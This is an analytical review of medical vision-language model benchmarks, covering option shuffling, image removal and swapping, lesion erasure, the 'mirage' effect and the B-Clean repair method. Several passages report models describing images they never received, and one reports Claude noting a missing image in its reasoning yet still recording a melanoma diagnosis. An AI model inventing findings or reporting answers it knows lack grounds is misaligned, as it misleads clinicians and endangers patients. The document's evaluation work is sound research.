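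Higher accuracy also doesn't imply stability. Reversing the options changed MedGemma's pneumonia score by 19 points and Gemma's by only 4, while on brain tumours both scores changed by 12. LLaVA and LLaVA-Med were about equally unstable on brain tumours. A developer who claims that medical training makes a model more reliable would have to show that reversing the options changes the tuned model's answers less than the original model's, and these comparisons show no such improvement.

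A hospital may also have to choose between a specialised model and a larger general one. On *MedQ-Deg* (2026), a benchmark of degraded medical images, GPT-5 scored 64.5 on average and the medical model MedGemma 27B scored 31.4. This shows that a medical label is a poor guide to which model will do better. It doesn't show that medical tuning did harm, because GPT-5 is a general frontier model.

McLaughlin and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, a size they considered realistic for hospitals with limited computing resources. Larger medical models may be more stable, and so may newer ones, such as the version described in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). A hospital could check a model's stability cheaply by asking about each image twice, with the order of the options reversed, and sending any case with conflicting answers to a radiologist. This would expose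 errors caused by the order of the options, but it would not detect a model that gives every patient the same diagnosis.

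## Removing, reordering and swapping parts of image questions

Pair scoring needs specially written questions, but researchers can also change one part of an existing exam question about an image, for instance by removing the picture or replacing it with a picture of another disease. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested six models this way, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The September 2025 preprint gives the scores for each test.

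| Test | Change | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the image | 743 from NEJM, 1,141 from *JAMA* |
| 2 | Remove the image when the answer depends on it | 175 from NEJM |
| 3 | Shuffle the options | The same 175 |
| 4 | Replace one to four distractors | The same 175 |
| 5 | Swap in an image of another disease | 40 from NEJM |
| 6 | Ask for step-by-step reasoning and read it | About 100 from NEJM and VQA-RAD |

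### Removing the image

The first test compares accuracy on the whole question with accuracy on the text alone.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | *JAMA*, with image | *JAMA*, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

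The sixth model, the open DeepSeek-VL2, scored below 40% on both benchmarks even with the images.

Most models' scores fell very little on *JAMA* cases when the images were removed. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a doctor could often answer from the text too. GPT-4o's score fell by only one point on *JAMA* but by almost 30 on *NEJM*, probably because it often declined to answer *NEJM* questions without the image, which counted as a wrong answer.

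Even on the NEJM questions, the text alone was often enough to get the right answer. If the 175 questions in the second test are all among these 743, GPT-5 got 85% of the other 568 right with the picture and 77% without it.

### Questions that need the image

Clinicians agreed that the 175 questions require the picture. The text of a typical question is only "What is the diagnosis?" followed by five diseases, so guessing should score 20%. The table also includes the third test, which shuffled the answer options.

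| Model | Image, original order | Image, shuffled | Text only, original order | Text only, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 70.9% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 70.3% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 64.0% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 46.9% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

Without the pictures, GPT-5 got 66 questions right, compared with the 35 expected from guessing. The difference is too large to be luck, so the text must have contained some cue, or the model had seen some of the questions before. NEJM's image questions are available online.

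The fact that GPT-5 answered at all is less informative, because the prompt referred to "the provided image" and told the model to reply only with one of the options. An exam candidate whose paper was missing a picture would also guess, since a blank answer earns nothing. GPT-4o, however, usually declined to answer despite the instruction.

One variant of the fourth test replaced a distractor with "Unknown", which let the models decline to guess. Gu and colleagues still counted the original diagnosis as the right answer, although "Unknown" would have been the sensible choice without a picture. GPT-5's score rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, which is roughly what would happen if it never chose "Unknown". Its wrong answers had made up 62.3% of the total, an average of about 15.6% for each of the four distractors. Removing one distractor and spreading its share proportionally over the other options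 would give a score of 37.7/84.4, or about 45%.

The preprint describes this rise as consistent across all models, but o3's score fell by more than three points. The preprint doesn't report how often each model chose "Unknown". GPT-5, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini never chose it in the three published examples.

So the forced choice only partly explains the models' answers. The wording may still have mattered, because "Unknown" in a list of diseases is a vague way to say the picture is missing. In CLEAR, models were much less likely to choose "I don't know" than "None of the above".

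Newer models do better when their instructions clearly describe an alternative to answering. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, told nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, that they could request a better image. When a plain grey rectangle replaced the picture in 183 cases, all nine did so and none reported the finding. These were yes-or-no questions, so the result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's, but it suggests that much of the guessing in exam-style tests comes from the format.

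### Changing the options

With the picture present, shuffling the answer options raised GPT-5's score from 116 correct answers to 124. Gemini and o3 also gained a few, while o4-mini lost six. Without the picture, shuffling lowered GPT-5's score by 10 questions, o3's by 11 and Gemini's by 7, but didn't lower o4-mini's.

Gu and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that models had learned where the right answers tend to be, but suggest the gains may be random variation. The gains and losses are similar in size, so random variation might explain both. The preprint does not report how much scores vary between identical runs.

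Even if the losses are real, the order of the options explains only a small part of GPT-5's success without pictures. With the options shuffled, it still got 56 questions right, 21 more than expected from guessing. Shuffling would have removed this advantage if the model had memorised only the letter of each correct answer, but not if it had memorised the answer itself, such as "dermatomyositis".

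As in the audit of written reasoning, though, overall scores can stay steady while individual answers change. In one example without an image, GPT-5 chose Paget disease with the options in their original order, but chose the correct answer, Chiari I malformation, after they were shuffled.

The fourth test replaced distractors with options from other questions, while keeping the right answer. GPT-5's scores moved in opposite directions with and without the picture:

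| Distractors replaced | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| Four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

GPT-5's text-only advantage over chance disappeared when the distractors changed, so it must have depended on the original combination of options. A preference for the sort of disease that tends to be the answer in an image quiz should have kept working, because the right answer was still on the list. Either GPT-5 recognised the question from the original options, or the way they related to one another pointed to the answer, but the test can't show which.

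A model that can't see the picture should score 20% on these questions, so the suspicious result is the original 37.7% rather than the fall to 20%. Gu and colleagues describe the fall as a "brittle dependency on dataset artifacts".

The results with the picture are even weaker evidence against the models. With all four distractors replaced, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the picture and 90.9% with it, a 71-point difference that can only come from the image. The preprint suggests "shallow elimination heuristics" as an explanation, but a doctor looking at a rash would also find it easier to rule out four unrelated diseases than four similar ones. The test is good evidence that GPT-5 gets useful information from medical pictures, although telling unrelated diseases apart is easier than most diagnosis.

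### Swapping in an image of another disease

In the fifth test, the researchers replaced the picture with one showing a disease from the wrong answer choices, which made that disease the right answer. They searched Google for similar-looking pictures of the same body part, made with the same type of imaging, and checked each one by hand.

| Model | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
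| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

These percentages fit 120 trials but not 40, since 83.3% of 40 isn't a whole number. The published examples show three replacement pictures for each question, which would give 120 trials from 40 questions. The sample is therefore larger than 40, though trials built on the same question are not fully independent.

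Gu and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorised links between pictures and answers. GPT-5's score of 51.7% doesn't support the extreme version of this claim, that models ignore the picture entirely. A model that repeated its old answer after the picture changed would score close to zero, and one that guessed at random would score 20%. GPT-5 followed the new picture about half the time, which is still far too unreliable for a clinic.

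The wrong answers would show how often models kept the original diagnosis after the picture was swapped, but the preprint includes individual answers for only three questions. Five models gave 45 answers to swapped pictures in these questions, of which 18 match the new picture, 12 repeat the original diagnosis and 15 name another disease. If the 27 errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong options, about seven would have repeated the original diagnosis, so the models may have favoured it somewhat. The researchers chose these questions as illustrations, so the counts don't give a reliable rate. All five models also gave the same wrong answer, Paget disease, for a picture meant to show a brain aneurysm, which suggests that the picture was a poor choice.

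The original pictures may be easier than their replacements. NEJM selects striking images, and models may have seen them online next to their diagnoses. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap may change a question's difficulty, but they did not run a control that swaps in a new picture of the same disease, such as another photograph of dermatomyositis. If GPT-5 lost 20 points on that control, only about 12 of the 32 points it lost when the diagnosis changed would need another explanation.

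*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models by replacing a chest X-ray with another patient's, chosen to have either the same label for the finding in question or the opposite one. Four systems kept between 74% and 82% of their originally correct answers when the label stayed the same. When it was reversed, they changed about half of them, so the finding evidently affected their answers, but the answers they kept were now wrong.

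Other systems hardly responded to the finding. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label, and 13.6% when the new X-ray had the same label. LLaVA-Med 7B changed fewer than 2% in either case. Nearly all of Mistral's 15.0% was therefore a response to having a different X-ray. Without the same-label swap, it would have looked like a modest ability to detect the finding.

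### Asking for the reasoning

For the sixth test, Gu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD. Accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points. They suggest that o4-mini benefited because it is smaller. The test may be weak evidence about the value of reasoning, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 already reason before they answer, and the request mainly makes them write out more of it. Raising o3's reasoning setting improved its results on OmniMedVQA only slightly.

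The researchers also read the models' explanations and found three recurring faults. Some explanations relied on a plausible but wrong rule of thumb. Others supported the right answer with invented visual details, sometimes describing a picture the model had never received. In others, the model worked through the picture in steps but misread it, and the later steps built on the mistake. The preprint gives examples of each fault but not how often it occurred, so readers can't tell whether any fault was more common in one model than another.

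### The robustness score

Gu and colleagues combine a model's results on the first five tests into one robustness score. The score is the average of 1 − *fᵢ*, where *fᵢ* is the model's fragility on test *i*, measured from 0 to 1.

The first component is the fall in accuracy without images, weighted by the size of each benchmark:

*f₁* = (1,141 × fall on *JAMA* + 743 × fall on NEJM) / (100 × 1,884)

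GPT-5 lost 3.68 points on *JAMA* and 13.33 on *NEJM*, so its *f₁* is (1,141 × 3.68 + 743 × 13.33)/188,400, or about 0.075. GPT-4o lost 1.05 and 29.62 points, so its *f₁* is about 0.123. GPT-4o is more fragile by this measure largely because of its loss on *NEJM*, where it tended to decline to answer.

The second component, *f₂*, uses the 175 questions that need the picture and rises when a model answers them correctly without it, whereas *f₁* rises when a model fails without the picture. *f₂* is the text-only score minus 20, divided by 80, with any negative result set to zero. GPT-5 gets (37.71 − 20)/80, or 0.221, and GPT-4o gets zero. The two effects don't cancel out, because a correct text-only answer to one of the 175 questions adds about 0.007 to *f₂*, while failing one more NEJM question without the picture adds only about 0.0005 to *f₁*.

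The third component is the fall in text-only accuracy after shuffling, and the fifth is the fall after swapping the image. The fourth is a weighted sum of three changes from the distractor test: half the fall in text-only accuracy when all four distractors change, plus 0.3 times the rise in accuracy with the image, plus 0.2 times the text-only gain from adding "Unknown". Applying these rules to the published scores gives:

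| Component | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Image removed, all questions | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| 2. Image removed, image needed | 0.221 | 0 |
| 3. Options shuffled | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| 4. Distractors replaced | 0.173 | 0.121 |
| 5. Image swapped | 0.317 | 0 |
| Robustness score | 0.83 | 0.95 |

GPT-4o is more robust than GPT-5 by this measure, which fits the preprint's argument that newer models can be as brittle as older ones, or more so. But the fifth component makes the comparison misleading. GPT-4o gets a perfect result on it because its accuracy rose slightly after the swap, from only 36.7%. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o on both the original and the swapped images, yet it received the worst fragility value in the table.

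A program that picked options at random would get a perfect robustness score of 1, since none of the changes would affect its accuracy. CLEAR's humility deficit has the same flaw. The fourth component also penalises GPT-5 for scoring 90.9% when the distractors were unrelated to the picture, although a competent doctor would show the same improvement. A buyer would learn more from the separate test results than from the combined score, and would need each model's accuracy alongside them.

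### What clinicians think each benchmark demands

The first test suggested that *JAMA* questions depend on their images much less than NEJM questions do. To describe such differences directly, Gu and colleagues asked clinicians to rate benchmarks from 1 to 3 on ten features. Five concern reasoning and five concern the image:

| Reasoning | Image |
|---|---|
| Number of reasoning steps | Whether the text alone is enough |
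| Need for the patient's background | Detail the reader must see |
| Dependence on changes over time | Importance of location |
| Uncertainty | Sensitivity to small changes in the image |
| Effect on clinical decisions | Need to compare several views or dates |

Three board-certified clinicians independently rated every benchmark on each feature, and the median rating became the benchmark's score for that feature. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most on whether the text alone was enough and least on how much visual detail a question required.

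The clinicians rated NEJM high on both reasoning and image demands. They judged that JAMA required substantial reasoning but that the text was enough to answer most of its questions. They rated three benchmarks as dependent on images but light on reasoning: VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA (figures from medical papers) and MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays with their reports). They rated OmniMedVQA low on both. A developer could therefore report a high average over several "multimodal" benchmarks even if much of it came from questions that need little visual skill.

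The ratings describe whole benchmarks, which can contain very different questions. NEJM rated high on image demands, yet GPT-5 got two-thirds of its questions right without the images. Labelling individual questions, as the researchers did for the 175, would help more in interpreting a score but would take far more of the clinicians' time.

Progress on one type of task also doesn't guarantee progress on another. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all five question-answering benchmarks in the preprint, including by 14 points on NEJM, but did slightly worse at writing reports for chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. On a measure of how well a report's clinical findings and their relations match those in the radiologist's report, GPT-5 scored 0.140, GPT-4o 0.153 and MedVERSA, a specialised medical model, 0.273. Automatic measures like this one compare a report with one radiologist's wording, so a valid report can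 lose points for mentioning different details.

### Whether the results still apply

The models in the study were out of date by the time *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026, as OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5. In a rerun on public data that month, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 79 of 100, compared with 69 for the earlier best. This is weak evidence of progress. If each point stands for one question and the two scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about six points. GPT-5.5 Pro may also have seen the questions in training, since they were public.

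*The Image Was Normal. AI Saw a Heart Attack* (Sinha, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still make related mistakes. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on two cases in which the written story suggested one thing and the image showed another. Each model answered each case five times. In the first case, a 56-year-old man had stomach discomfort after a spicy lunch, and his heart tracing was normal. None of the 30 answers was right. Most reported signs of a heart attack that weren't on the tracing, and GPT-5.5 recommended an emergency heart procedure every time.

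The second case was a boy with a rash who had recently been hiking. In all 30 runs the models diagnosed Lyme disease and chose doxycycline, but the expected answer was cephalexin for an infected insect bite. When the researchers removed the story and left only the photograph, 21 of the 30 answers were right, so the story had led most of the models to misdiagnose a rash they could identify from the photograph alone.

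It is debatable whether the rash case is an error. The expected answer relies partly on the rash having no bull's-eye pattern, but many Lyme rashes don't have one, and the boy was also tired and had sore muscles. A doctor might reasonably treat him for Lyme disease. The normal heart tracing is a much clearer error. Sinha and colleagues work for Mercor, a company that sells medical test data. They published only these two cases in detail, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

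Gurram and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled test in November 2026. Swapping a whole picture changes everything in it, so they erased only the abnormality, such as a polyp or a tumour, and used software to fill the gap with something resembling the surrounding tissue. They then asked models whether the abnormality was present. Because a model might answer "no" just because it noticed the editing, they also made a control version in which they left the abnormality alone and filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere.

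Their main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap, is the share of erased images on which the model stops reporting the finding, minus the same share for the control images. The gap is zero for a model that always gives the same answer or one that reacts only to signs of editing. The table covers 219 images with an abnormality and 288 unedited images without one.

| Model | Correct when the finding is there | Reported after erasure | Reported on normal images | Evidence sensitivity gap |
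|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

The three commercial models were almost equally accurate when the finding was present, but differed by up to 18 percentage points in how often they reported it when it was no longer there. In a smaller test, neither telling the models to be cautious nor giving them more time to reason solved the problem.

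Some of these reports may have been correct, because erasing a tumour can leave swelling or other signs behind. A specialist who didn't know which images had been edited looked at 36 of the erased images and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 images that the specialists accepted as clear, the nine commercial models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (confidence interval 32% to 56%). So imperfect erasure explains part of the problem but not most of it. When the paper appeared, only one radiologist and one gastroenterologist had read the images, and more radiologists were still reading them.

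The question's wording also had a large effect. On images with the polyp erased, the commercial models still answered "yes" 27% of the time when asked about a polyp and 52% of the time when asked about any abnormality. The broader question is a less reliable test because "yes" is correct if the image shows some other problem.

MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on images edited in the same way, did far better than the commercial models on the erasure test. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos. Each pair came from one patient and had one frame with a polyp and one without. On these pairs its gap fell to 0.243, the same as for the model it was built from. Adding unedited images to the training raised the gap to 0.612 on videos from a hospital that had supplied no training data. This second version did better on real video but worse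 on one new set of edited images, where it reported 22.0% of the erased findings as present, compared with 8.3% for the first version.

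## A text-only model that topped a chest X-ray benchmark

Gurram and colleagues showed models real pictures with the abnormality erased. Models will also describe pictures they never received, without any sign of doubt. Mohammad Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University named this the mirage effect in *Mirage* (March 2026). In ordinary hallucination, by contrast, a model adds false details to an image it does have. A mirage can produce a correct answer, because the wording of a question often reveals the answer.

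The same study trained a small language model that can't accept images, and the model took first place on a large chest X-ray benchmark. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is flawed, but much weaker evidence about how other models read X-rays.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

To measure the effect, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without any images. One question asked for an interpretation of "this chest X-ray", and others asked about number plates, birds and paintings. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as mirages, and the frontier models produced them over 60% of the time on average.

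The invented details were often specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke on a brain scan and named the artery involved.

Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark tests, raised the mirage rate for almost all of them. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat products than in the programming interfaces that developers use, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that difference.

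The researchers used a similar prompt to find out which diseases a model invents. They told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached, without attaching one, and asked for a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. The answers leaned towards disease. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, the answers favoured conditions that need immediate follow-up. A hospital system that lost a scan could therefore raise a false alarm instead of reporting an error.

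The bias towards disease probably reflects the images and questions in the training data. People publish medical images because they show something abnormal, and they rarely ask for a "final diagnosis" of a healthy brain. The prompt also gave the model false information about the attachment, so the test imitates a software fault reasonably well but is a poor guide to how Gemini reads scans it has received.

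Newer models vary widely in how often they invent a diagnosis. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, sent nearly the same prompt to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually adding the patient's age, sex and race. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, reports that the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 replies. GPT-5.4 did so for all 36 combinations of patient and image type, Claude for six, and Gemini hardly ever. Vohra's reply form had a field for whether an image was present and allowed an empty diagnosis, which made it easier to decline than in the Stanford test. The lower rate may be due as much to the form as to improvements in the models.

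Changing a single word in the prompt also changed Claude's results. When a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. When the prompt said "skin lesion" instead, it declined all 100 times. In 62 of the 94 melanoma replies, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but filled in the diagnosis anyway. A doctor reading the full reply would notice the problem, but hospital software that read only the diagnosis field would record a melanoma.

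### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also wanted to know how much of a benchmark score survives without images. They defined the mirage score as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 877 of the 2,000 questions (43.9%) in MedXpertQA-MM, the image part of MedXpertQA, without the images. With the images it scored 65.5%, so its mirage score is 43.9/65.5, or 67%.

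The study tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three were medical or biological: MedXpertQA-MM, VQA-RAD and MicroVQA, which covers microscope images. The other three tested general academic knowledge and video. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images or video. The average share kept on each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

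The next table calculates individual scores from counts that the researchers published for three of the models.

| Model | Benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
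| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MicroVQA | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them, so its lead came from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points when they were added. This conflicts with the paper's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. The figures may come from a different run than the one behind that statement.

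A bigger problem is that the mirage score doesn't account for guessing. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), one model scored 94% on balanced yes-or-no questions with images. Without images, it answered "no" to everything and scored 50%. Its mirage score would be 53%, although it got nothing useful from the text. The version of VQA-RAD in the Stanford study consists of yes-or-no questions, so high mirage scores there are partly a result of the format. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies gives a fairer ratio. MedXpertQA-MM has five options, so the chance level is 20% and GPT-5.1's adjusted score is (43.9 − 20)/(65.5 − 20), or 52.5%.

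That is still a lot, and some of it is legitimate, because a question about treatment may describe the patient well enough for a doctor to answer without the picture. The models also had to pick an option, as they did on the 175 NEJM questions that need the picture, so an answer doesn't show that a model failed to detect the missing image.

Another part may come from familiarity with the benchmarks. The prompts named the dataset, and in a separate comparison Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt included the dataset's name. The name contains no medical information, so the model had probably learned something about how these datasets are written or had seen some of the questions.

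### Training on the questions alone

The Stanford group then tested how well a model without images could score using textual cues. They chose ReXVQA (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from about 160,000 chest X-ray studies at four US health systems. It has about 696,000 four-option questions, including about 573,000 for training and 41,000 in a private test set.

Asadi and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters. Its developer released it about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. They then trained it on 100,000 of the public questions and answers, with the images removed, using one small computer, and called the result a "super-guesser".

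On the held-out questions, the super-guesser beat every frontier multimodal model tested and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. It also wrote explanations that described X-rays it had not been given, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

The human comparison is weaker than it sounds. The readers in Pal and colleagues' study were three radiology residents, doctors still in specialist training, who scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on a sample of 200 cases. None had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, and they answered far fewer questions than the model. The result doesn't suggest that a text-only model could do a radiologist's job, since it can't examine a patient's X-ray.

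The result proves that a model can top ReXVQA without looking at the X-rays. Random guessing would score about 25%, and every point above that must have come from the text. The model probably didn't memorise the test questions, because they were held out from its training. The training and test questions must therefore contain the same kinds of cue.

The text-only model's high score probably comes from how Pal and colleagues made the questions. Using only the radiologists' reports, without the X-rays, GPT-4o turned each report into bullet points, then turned those into a question with one right answer and three wrong ones. It wrote the training and test questions in the same way, so any pattern in how it phrased right and wrong answers would appear in both.

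Radiologists' reporting habits could also help a model answer without seeing the X-ray. Over a third of the questions ask about findings that are absent, and routine reports tend to rule out the same few problems, such as a collapsed lung. A model could learn what these are and choose one of them. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 scored 79.5% on the questions about absent findings and only 36.4% on those about findings that are present, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

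Pal and colleagues had radiologists check 200 questions against the images and found only one mismatch. This shows that the answers agree with the X-rays, but it doesn't show that the X-rays are needed to find the answers. Pal and colleagues don't describe any check that involved answering the questions without the images.

### Why this doesn't show that frontier models ignore images

The super-guesser shows what a model can do after practising on a benchmark's text, but not how other models answer when they have an image. If the frontier models had used the same cues just as effectively, they should have scored about as well as the super-guesser, but they scored lower. They may have used some of the cues, the image, or both.

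A useful control would be to train a similar model on the same 100,000 questions with the images included. Any improvement over the super-guesser would show how much the X-rays add once a model has learned the benchmark's patterns.

Tests that remove images can't establish whether a model uses them either, because they show only how it answers without them. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers without the X-rays, which suggests heavy reliance on text. But it was one of the four systems that responded to the finding in the study's swap test, so the X-ray evidently affected its answers when it had one.

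The same study shows why pooled scores are misleading. A text-only version of MedGemma 27B scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the five multimodal models. On one block of questions it scored 91.8%, but every finding in that block was present, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Google's Gemma 4 26B, which had the images, beat the text-only model by 14 points on the questions both answered. A poor benchmark can therefore hide a model's ability to interpret images, or suggest that ability in a model without it.

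Some commentary went well beyond the evidence. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, concluded that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques appear. The Stanford study tested how models answer questions without images, which is weak evidence about work that people do with images. Asadi himself told Live Science that AI models are "very good at interpreting images", but warned that they are also good at sounding convincing.

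### Guessing versus assuming an image is present

To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model. They tested GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects.

GPT-5.1 did worse on all three when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without that instruction in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. If the instruction made no difference, a split that uneven would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

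The researchers suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when it is told the image is missing, but that when it treats an image as present, it answers as if it had seen one that fits, using associations it would not otherwise use. This is possible, but the instructions differed in other ways. The guessing prompt asked the model to write down its reason, and it came after a standard prompt that still referred to "the provided image". If GPT-5.1 had seen some of the questions in training, their usual format might also have helped it to recall the answers. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

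Whichever is right, a benchmark designer who asks a model to guess will fail to identify some questions that the same model can answer without the image.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the habit of assuming an image to the way developers train models. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer. A model that ignores images pays a penalty equal to

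I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the model knows the question Q. If the wording of a yes-or-no question gives no clue, an image that settles the answer is worth one bit. If the wording already makes "yes" 90% likely, the image is worth only 0.47 bits, so the model has less reason to learn to use it. Ordinary training examples also never leave out the image, so nothing teaches the model to object when one is missing.

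To reduce mirages, the researchers showed a model each training question with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trained it to decline in all but the first case. Across 15 set-ups, the share of blank or wrong images that produced mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the models also sometimes declined valid images. One model did so between 3.5% and 25% of the time, depending on the training run, and the higher rate would make it impractical for a radiology department.

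*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses an independent image encoder to check whether the image matches the question before releasing the answer, which avoids retraining the model. Without the check, 14 models had mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. The check lowered the rate to 7.5%.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues also proposed a way to repair existing benchmarks, called B-Clean. It has four steps:

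1. Ask every model in the comparison all the questions without the images and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then remove any further questions it gets right.
4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

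For example, if GPT-5.1 can answer a question about a tumour from the text alone, B-Clean removes that question for all the models. The researchers skipped step 3 in their own test, so the remaining questions could still contain patterns like those the super-guesser learned. The table shows how many questions were left and how each model's accuracy changed.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
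|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The paper emphasises that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, but they are now separated by only about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, which could easily be noise. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout.

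B-Clean also removes questions that models answer correctly by luck, so the removal of three-quarters of each benchmark doesn't mean that all those questions were faulty. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of questions, even if every question required the image. Adding more models would remove still more questions.

The drops in accuracy are also hard to interpret because the procedure keeps only the questions that the models got wrong when guessing from the text. The wording of some of these questions may suggest a wrong answer, making them harder than a typical question that needs an image. This selection effect could explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

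The selection does make the score on the remaining questions a useful test of whether a model uses images. A model that ignored the images and always repeated its text-only answer would score zero. Some answers would change by chance on a second run, so GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is weak evidence of image use, but its 67.1% on MMMU-Pro is far too high for chance changes to explain. Although the study raised doubts about models' vision, it also contains good evidence that they use images on some tasks.

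Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that a cleaned score applies only to the models used in the cleaning. A hospital that added a fourth model would have to repeat the cleaning, and the other models' scores would change. This makes B-Clean suitable for comparing a few models at one time but not for tracking progress over several years.

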